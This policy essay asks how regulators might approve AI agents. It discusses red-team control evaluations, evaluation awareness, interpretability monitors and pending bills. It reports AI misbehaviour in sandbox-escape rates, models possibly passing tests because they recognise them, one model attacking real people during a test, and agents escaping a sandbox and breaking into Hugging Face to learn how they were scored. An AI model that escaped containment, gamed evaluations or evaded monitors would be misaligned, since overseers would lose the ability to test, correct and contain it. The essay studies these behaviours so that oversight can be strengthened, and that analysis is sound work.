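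A developer can also run out of hard tests. Once models get nearly everything right, a test no longer shows how far their abilities extend. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research had reached that point by February, so its claim that the models fell short of a dangerous level rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that even the best task-based tests had reached the same point by August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

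Capability tests are still the strongest evidence available. Completing a task proves that a model can do it. If an agent is weak, its developer can also leave a wide margin between the abilities it shows in tests and those that would make it dangerous.

### Evidence that safeguards would stop it

If the payroll agent runs on a model that is good at hacking, its developer has to rely more on safeguards. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines how to test them, using the example of an agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive information. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, builds a model that tries to leak data and runs it in a copy of the real workplace. The argument for safety depends on showing that the red team made the model as good at leaking as the real agent could be, that the safeguards will work at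 least as well in use as in the test, and that any prediction from the results is cautious.

This method is attractive because the developer does not need to know the agent's intentions. The developer assumes the worst and measures whether the safeguards hold. In the payroll case, the red team might hide 200 flaws among ordinary code changes. If a monitoring program and a human reviewer together catch 190 of them, the chance of missing a given flaw is about 5%.

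How bad that is depends on the harm. If a single flaw is enough to send a month's salaries to a thief, the developer has to accept a 5% chance of missing it. If the harm requires three flaws in a row to get through, and the company shuts the agent down after catching any one of them, the chance is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, provided the misses are independent. Anthropic's report makes a similar distinction between reversible and irreversible threats. It argues that a misaligned model would probably attempt a reversible harm several times, giving people a good chance to catch an attempt and repair the damage. For irreversible harm, only a safeguard that blocks the action in time helps, because a monitor that reads the logs the next morning would be too late.

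Red-team results also go out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow people to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. A developer would therefore have to repeat the red-team exercise for each new model, even if the safeguards had not changed.

### Evidence that it would not try

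Behavioural tests give a model the opportunity to misbehave and record what it does. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A sandbox is an environment meant to isolate a model from everything outside it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

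This large improvement shows how much behaviour can change between two models from the same company, but 3.1% is still a lot for an agent with production credentials. If the payroll agent met such a gap 200 times a day and behaved as Mythos 5.2 did in the test, it would exploit about six of them. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising the test, and the percentages alone cannot show how much.

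The developer also has to measure the right thing. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company advises against designing safety tests that rely on how often a model refuses. A model that refuses to discuss suicide at all would score well on refusals while failing a person in crisis. Likewise, a coding agent that refused every request mentioning a password would look cautious but be useless for payroll software, and testers would learn little from its refusals about what it does with a password once it has one. Anthropic also recommends testing with long conversations over single questions, because people often get harmful help from a model gradually.

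### What a pass is worth when the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under test in 96% of cases in AISI's alignment tests. At that rate, 1,000 cases would include only 40 in which the model did not raise the possibility. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate when it suspected nothing was below about 7.5%.

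Some of those 40 may not count either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Mowshowitz says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes silently, and quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness.

Models also suspect tests when there are none. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) reports how often OpenAI found six models writing that they suspected a test. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent. These false suspicions may even help, because a misaligned model that often mistakes real work for a test has a reason to behave well during real work. The benefit shrinks as models get better at telling the two apart.

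Recognising a test does not make a model misaligned, since an aligned model may recognise it too and behave in the same way as it always does. The problem is that a pass no longer separates the two. Suppose that a regulator starts with a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, and that aligned models pass a behavioural test 99% of the time. Let q be the share of misaligned models that pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passed is misaligned is

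0.05 × q / (0.05 × q + 0.95 × 0.99).

| Misaligned models that pass (q) | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, because most recognise the test | about 4.1% | about 51% |
| 10%, because few recognise it | about 0.5% | about 83% |

Passing the weaker test barely changes the regulator's initial estimate of 5%. The blogger nostalgebraist had a similar reaction to the system card for Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic described its safety tests of that model. Nostalgebraist kept wondering whether a deceptive model would have produced the same results, despite not thinking the model was dangerous.

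Running more tests helps only if each has an independent chance of detecting misalignment. If misaligned models pass each of ten independent tests 80% of the time, a model that passes all ten has about a 0.6% chance of being misaligned. But if the same 80% of misaligned models recognise every test and pass, the chance is about 4.4%. This is slightly higher than after one test, because some aligned models will have failed the other nine by accident.

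Failing even the weaker test still raises the chance that a model is misaligned from 5% to about 51%. A failure seems to matter even if the model thought nothing was real, although a developer may be tempted to dismiss it for that reason. AISI faced this question after an incident in July, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the security test it was taking. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believed it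 was in a simulation. Their recommendation seems right, especially for an agent that could wrongly believe nothing is real.

The calculation depends on q, which a developer can measure only by testing misaligned models. The developer can train a few on purpose and see how many pass. Anthropic has done such experiments and regards them as some evidence that it would notice severe misalignment. But a deliberately misaligned model may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by itself, and the developer would then underestimate q. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, and it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened them.

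### Looking inside the network

If a model can fake its behaviour, an alternative is to examine the network that produces it. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how the network uses them. A complete account would be excellent evidence, because a regulator could check whether the payroll agent was planning to keep the password without waiting for it to try.

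Nobody has such an account of a frontier model, and producing one is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account has proven difficult, so the team is moving to safety work that can pay off within 18 months. Translating a network's internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this on models in use, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

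An unreliable tool can still be useful if its errors differ from those of the behavioural tests. Suppose a monitor of internal activity misses 30% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 2% of aligned ones. If a model has passed the weaker test and the monitor doesn't flag it, the chance that it is misaligned falls from about 4.1% to about 1.3%. The 30% is invented, and the true miss rate would be hard to establish because the developer would again need misaligned models to measure it on. The calculation also assumes that whatever lets a misaligned model pass the behavioural test does not help it avoid being flagged by the monitor.

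For now, examining an agent's internal activity can strengthen a safety case but is not enough on its own. It is most persuasive when it finds a problem. If a monitor detects a plan to deceive the reviewer, the developer should investigate even if the agent's behaviour looks perfect. Finding no such plan doesn't show that there is none, because the monitor may have translated the internal activity poorly.

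### Records from limited use

Real use avoids some of the problems of tests because the work and the users are genuine. The developer could let 50 companies try the coding agent for 90 days. If the agent releases 20 changes a day at each company and a person checks each one, that makes 50 × 20 × 90 = 90,000 releases. If nobody finds a harmful one, the rule of three puts the rate of harmful releases below about 1 in 30,000.

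That figure assumes the checkers would have noticed every harmful change. If they would spot only half, the limit doubles to about 1 in 15,000, and a well-hidden flaw may be even harder to spot. The records are also only as reliable as whoever keeps them, and even a well-resourced company can miss problems. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse that it had failed to notice for eleven months.

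Osogami's proposal to let agents take longer sequences of actions as experience builds up relies on records like these. A new sequence must be sufficiently similar to ones that people know from experience to be very low-risk. This test works well for mistakes, since a bookkeeping error in March looks much like one in April, but it works badly for deception. Osogami notes that an agent may act harmlessly until a certain date, or wait until its supervisors are not paying attention. A clean record also covers only the model that produced it. Anthropic (2025) left most post-release evidence out of its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 so that the same analysis could apply to later models.

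Developers usually combine records with other evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers how people use the model, experience with earlier models, checks on the training data, and tests of abilities that a dangerous model would need, such as keeping a secret. For the payroll agent, records from limited use would probably be the best evidence about ordinary bugs but poor evidence about sabotage.

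### Letting outsiders attack the case

Once the developer has finished its safety case, outside reviewers should try to refute it. They can question the list of harms, repeat the tests with better tools, and look for evidence that would have been the same even if the agent were dangerous. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model. Such a review may catch errors, but it doesn't replace an outside review.

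METR reviewed that report's section on misalignment in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

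The structure of Anthropic's argument explains part of this verdict. The report's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods the company uses to check on them. Many of the later claims rely on this one, including the claim that the models would not try to undermine those methods. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, but that is reassuring only if a misaligned model could not have hidden the signs. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its case, that covert capabilities may be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than it believes.

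Outsiders can also press a developer to say what probabilities its words stand for. Anthropic calls unknown, severe misalignment that is present across most situations "very unlikely", and says that people are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. One reader might take this as a 1% chance of misalignment and a 70% chance of preventing the catastrophe, which leaves a risk of 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%. Another might take it as 5% and 60%, which leaves 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. The second risk is almost seven times the first, enough to decide whether a system is approved under a numerical ceiling. If the developer gave numbers, a regulator could see how much risk it was being asked to accept, although the evidence itself would be no better.

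### Stating what would void the case

A safety case covers a particular model in a particular setting, so it should list the events that would invalidate it. Anthropic's pilot report on Opus 4 set conditions under which the same case would cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The payroll agent's list might look like this.

| Event | What it undermines |
|---|---|
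| The developer retrains or replaces the model | The whole case, until someone repeats the main tests |
| The payroll company gives the agent internet access | The list of harms |
| The model succeeds at a stage of the test attack where it used to fail | The claim that it cannot do it |
| A red team gets more than 5% of its planted flaws past the monitor and the reviewer | The claim that safeguards would stop it |
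| The agent hides an action from its reviewer, even during a test | The claim that it would not try |
| Six months pass | Any claim that depended on which tools and scaffolds were available |

Someone other than the developer should be able to check each event. "The agent becomes significantly more capable" would be a poor entry, because the developer could argue for months about whether it had happened. Once the case is void, the ban applies to the agent again.

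### How the case ages

The outside reviewers' confidence in limited capability is the part of the case most likely to become outdated. In January, METR (2026) noted that AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, they double about every three and a half months. If the payroll agent can manage tasks that take a person four hours, and the developer argues that serious sabotage would take 40, new models would close that tenfold gap in just under a year. In the 18 months that Anthropic's interpretability team has set itself, horizons would grow 36-fold.

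The pace may now be faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Reviewers have trouble keeping up. METR published its judgement of the July models on 20 October, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks later.

As the margin disappears, the developer has to rely on safeguards and then on the agent's good intentions, for which the evidence is weakest. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that the agent was capable of a disaster, a 5% chance that it would try and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail gave a risk of 1 in 400. If a later model is certainly capable, the risk rises to 0.05 × 0.50, or 1 in 40. Passing the behavioural test that most misaligned models recognise would lower it only to about 1 in 50.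 To bring the risk back to roughly 1 in 400, the model would have to pass the stronger test, which only a tenth of misaligned models pass, and no developer can yet show that it has such a test for a frontier model.

The developer could also ask for fewer permissions. If the agent only proposed fixes, and a programmer at the payroll company checked each one for flaws before releasing it, a single hidden flaw would get through only if the programmer missed it. The company would save less money and would have to make sure the programmer kept reading each fix.

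## Deciding who approves, and at which stage

Once the payroll agent's developer has finished its safety case, somebody has to accept or reject it while a rejection can still prevent harm. The best-known accident of 2026 happened before the obvious time for this decision, which is just before public release, when customers first get access to a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in computer systems, deliberately leaving safeguards off. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that an agent running on two of the models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, escaped its sandbox and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

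METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

Requiring approval at release could not have stopped this attack, because OpenAI had not released the prototype. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, but their bill would not have covered the attack either. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

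### Four points for approval

A law could require approval at any of four points, or at several of them.

| Approval before | What the approver can examine | What a refusal prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run | The plan, the developer's security, results from smaller models | The model's existence, and so its theft or escape | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Internal deployment | The trained model | Harm from giving the model real work and company credentials | Harm during training and testing |
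| Public release | The model, plus records of its use inside the company | Misuse by customers, and copies that nobody can recall | Theft, and anything the model does inside the company |
| A major modification | The changed system, compared with the old one | New dangers in an approved system | Changes that nobody reports |

Only approval before training could have stopped OpenAI's prototype from being built. But at that point there is no model to test, so the approver would have to rely on forecasts and would probably approve most plans with conditions. California may try something similar. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would require independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

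Requiring approval before internal deployment is circular, because the developer has to run the model to collect the evidence, and at OpenAI running it caused the harm. Drug law handles this well by having the regulator review the experiment long before it reviews the drug. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send its trial plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects.

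An AI regulator could likewise approve the test environment before a developer puts a capable model in it. At OpenAI, inspectors would have asked whether the sandbox could hold agents that were skilled at breaking into computers and had their safeguards off. They might have missed the sandbox's weakness, but they would have been looking for one. Anthropic blamed its models' three break-ins on a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. That looks much easier to catch, and an inspector with a short checklist could probably have prevented it.

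Whether approval matters more before internal deployment or before release depends on the danger. An agent can escape from its developer's computers as easily as from a customer's, so a rule meant to prevent loss of control has to apply before internal deployment. Misuse mostly begins at release, when access extends beyond a few thousand employees whom the company knows.

Approval after modification is hard because developers change their models constantly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write criteria for which changes count as substantial. If the criteria are too broad, the approver will spend its time reviewing trivial updates. If they are too narrow, a developer can change an approved agent a little at a time until it is a different agent.

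### Who tests and who decides

A government laboratory doesn't depend on the developer for money, and its staff can hold security clearances. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews.

The government may lack the capacity too. Several proposals rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a requirement for approval before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It adds that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from scratch.

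Supporters of private verifiers reply that a government laboratory would not yet have many tests to run. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers by arguing that "the tests don't exist yet". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, since best practice will change. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases.

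Competition among verifiers would help if they competed to find problems, but a verifier chosen and paid by the company under review has a reason to find few. A verifier with five clients of equal size may lose a fifth of its income if it refuses to approve one of them. Anthropic's draft bill tries to address this by letting developers pay evaluators only if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators can still hope that such a report will get them hired again next year. It would be better for the regulator to collect the fees and assign the verifiers.

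The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a strong reason to be strict. However, they would have to judge whether a developer's precautions keep a model's catastrophic risk below its expected benefits. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a developer free to choose its verifier would hire the more optimistic one.

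Evaluators can also work inside the company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

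Evaluators inside a company can see how it uses a model, which no outside test can show. Unlike a government's bank examiners, they are there by invitation and can't order anyone to stop. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff wants the law to require independent monitors at every company. METR appears in both announcements and has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which suggests that the expertise is scarce.

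Redaction can make an outside assessment much less useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern about a public report, but under a default ban, the official who decides must be able to read everything, including what the public version leaves out.

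The developer is the remaining candidate. It knows the model best and can test it as soon as it exists. Developers will have to do most of the testing under any system, but they should not also decide whether to approve the model, because they lose the most from a refusal.

### Six proposals

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two weeks earlier, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Maloy said "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A discussion draft has followed. Hashim and colleagues compare both proposals with Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The table adds three proposals, based on their sponsors' summaries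 or, for Anthropic's confidential draft, on press reports. A dash marks a detail that those sources don't give.

| Proposal | Approval point | Tester | Decider | Binding standard | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent verifiers | New Commerce Department regulator | Approval required, on criteria not described | — |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary, who can block release | Safety standards set by government | Mostly after 18 months; emergency orders almost at once |
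| FRONTIER Act (revised) | None required, but government can block dangerous models | Independent verifiers | New Commerce Department regulator | No federal safety standards | July text: most rules within 180 days, company frameworks within a year |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Development paused until reviews exist | New federal agency | New federal agency | Permanent ban on superintelligence; other rules to follow | Pause lasts until the agency is ready |
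| AI Threat Prevention Act | Before use or deployment | Independent testers | — | Required testing; ban on the most dangerous systems | — |
| Anthropic's draft | None required | Independent evaluators | Federal court, if Commerce asks | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | — |

MONITOR comes closest to the default ban in form, but it applies at release, so it would not have covered OpenAI's prototype. The SAFE AI draft and the AI Threat Prevention Act would apply before a company uses a model internally. But they could still miss an accident during testing unless "use" includes tests, which a drafter should state explicitly.

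FRONTIER mainly regulates companies. As King describes the July version, verifiers judge whether a very large developer has a safety framework that would work if the company followed it. This takes less work than examining every model, but a company with an excellent framework can still misconfigure a sandbox. Representative Jayapal's framework covers both companies and individual systems. Broadband Breakfast reports that AI companies would need a public charter and that high-risk systems would need separate approval. Companies would have to renew the charter every ten years, which is a very long time in this field.

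Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft does not mention the harm from failing to block the model.

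The same draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". He is probably right, since a developer could meet the requirement with the cheapest audit. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording that overrides state law, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

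### What could happen in 18 months

The SAFE AI draft is the strongest of the three main congressional proposals, but most of it would take effect 18 months after it became law. Anthropic's recent releases give an idea of how long that is. In the 18 months to early December 2026, the company released at least these models at or near its frontier, to some or all customers:

| Model | When |
|---|---|
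| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | By the start of July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | By early November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 |

That makes eight releases, or about one every ten weeks, counting each Fable and Mythos pair once and leaving out smaller models such as Haiku. If Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027, most of it would apply from July 2028. At that pace, Anthropic alone would have released another eight models by then, and businesses would depend on several of them.

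The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost from the start, but the law would otherwise allow agents by default for its first year and a half, regardless of its standards.

Some delay is hard to avoid, because an agency has to hire people and write rules that will hold up in court. But the rules don't all need to take effect at the same time. Giving government evaluators access to test environments requires much less preparation than writing a complete safety standard, so it could start within weeks.

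The Sanders and Casar bill removes the gap by pausing advanced development until the new agency is ready. A company that wants to avoid review gains from a slow start at the agency under the SAFE AI draft, but under this bill it would want the agency to open as soon as possible. Opponents of AI, however, could prolong the pause by denying the agency money.

### What binds companies now

Congress has considered licensing before. OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A Senate framework from that period, published by Sen. Blumenthal's office, would have required developers of models like GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body and test those models before deployment. Congress did not pass it, and the current federal system is mostly voluntary.

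An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June tells agencies to create a framework for reviewing frontier models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

The September accord was equally voluntary and at first had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline, in White House wording quoted by Reuters.

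The auditors have no deadline. A company could hire auditors on 31 December, release a new model in March and receive a damning report in June without breaking any of these promises.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Federal agencies | Agencies must build the review framework; developers may ignore it |
| White House accord | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing legally enforceable |
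| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators | What each agreement provides |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | Published safety frameworks and incident reports, but no approval |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that California's law is already in force and that New York's and Illinois's laws start in January. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's newer proposals are only recommendations to a legislature that returns on 7 December, as Rob Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

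The word "voluntary" slightly understates the government's influence. Lau and colleagues describe a standoff over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that ended around the start of July, when the administration lifted export controls on the models. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company may therefore wait for official approval that no statute requires. This gives the public some protection, but it is a poor substitute for a rule, because officials can treat similar companies differently and companies can't find out in advance what evidence would be enough.

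In July the administration was also considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries, but it would depend on the industry for money. This creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many of the laboratories' views on safety are sincere, but says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the laboratories are also commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. That vulnerability lends some weight to David Sacks's complaint about Amodei's call for a slowdown.

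### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. It relied on this system for the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing presented as an update of a design from the 1960s.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October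 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

Delegation made some sense, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, but they worked for a company in a hurry. The House Transportation Committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites an internal survey from 2016 in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure. The people who might have objected to the stronger software also had an outdated description of it.

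An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a verifier approves the payroll agent when it can only propose fixes, and the developer later lets it release them. If the developer reports this as a routine update, the approval will stay in place even though the verifier never assessed the agent's ability to release fixes. The approver needs to be notified of changes automatically, for example through a record of every new permission, rather than rely on the developer to decide which ones are important.

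The FAA was also slow to act against an aircraft it had approved. After the first crash, its own analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China and the European Union had done so. An agency that withdraws approval may have to admit that it was wrong to give it, so a law could assign the decision to withdraw approval to officials who took no part in granting it.

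### The debate over an FDA for AI

People who want approval before release often ask for "an FDA for AI". Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They doubt that simply copying the FDA would work. An AI model is harder than a pill to define as a product, and nobody can list its possible harms with much confidence. The harms can also spread beyond the people who use it, and responsibility is divided among the many firms that build, adapt and run AI systems.

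These are good objections to copying the FDA, but they are weaker against a default ban under which regulators approve an agent for a stated job with stated permissions, because the payroll agent is much easier to define than the model behind it. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They suggest that governments developing it learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. But a government that waits for better tests has to choose what to allow in the meantime.

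The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, draws a more favourable lesson in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It emphasises that the FDA produces information as well as keeping unsafe drugs off the market. Drug companies run expensive trials because they can't sell their drugs without them, but AI developers largely choose what to investigate and publish. A default ban would make developers pay to find out things about their agents that they might prefer not to know, which is one of the strongest practical arguments for it.

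The FDA's history also suggests that review deadlines can compromise safety. Since 1992, drug companies have helped pay for reviews, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for completing them. Carpenter and two colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but the finding is plausible because reviewers who are short of time may settle doubts in the applicant's favour.

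Deadlines matter even more under Gottheimer's American AI Security Act. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that the developer could deploy the model if the government failed to finish in time, so a missed deadline would lift the ban on release.

As a rough estimate, if five developers each released models as often as Anthropic has, they would release 40 in 18 months, or about 27 a year. At 60 days per review, the agency would need between four and five teams working all year. If the law also required approval before internal deployment and after major modifications, the number of reviews might triple, and the agency would need about 13 teams. With only ten, it would miss almost a quarter of its deadlines or rush its work.

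Under a true default ban, an agent would stay forbidden if the agency missed its review deadline. This is safer, but it lets an understaffed or hostile agency block a good product by doing nothing. One compromise is to let the developer run a trial after the deadline, in which the agent has few permissions and a person approves each action. The developer would get some benefit from its work, and the reviewers would get more evidence.

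### Taking approval back

California's experience with Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows how quickly regulators can scale back permission. In August 2023, the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

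On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

The department said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, and that it had learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise denied withholding anything. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a bad internet connection had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In either case, the regulator relied on the company to describe its own accident. An AI regulator with its own copy of an agent's logs would not have to rely on the company's account.

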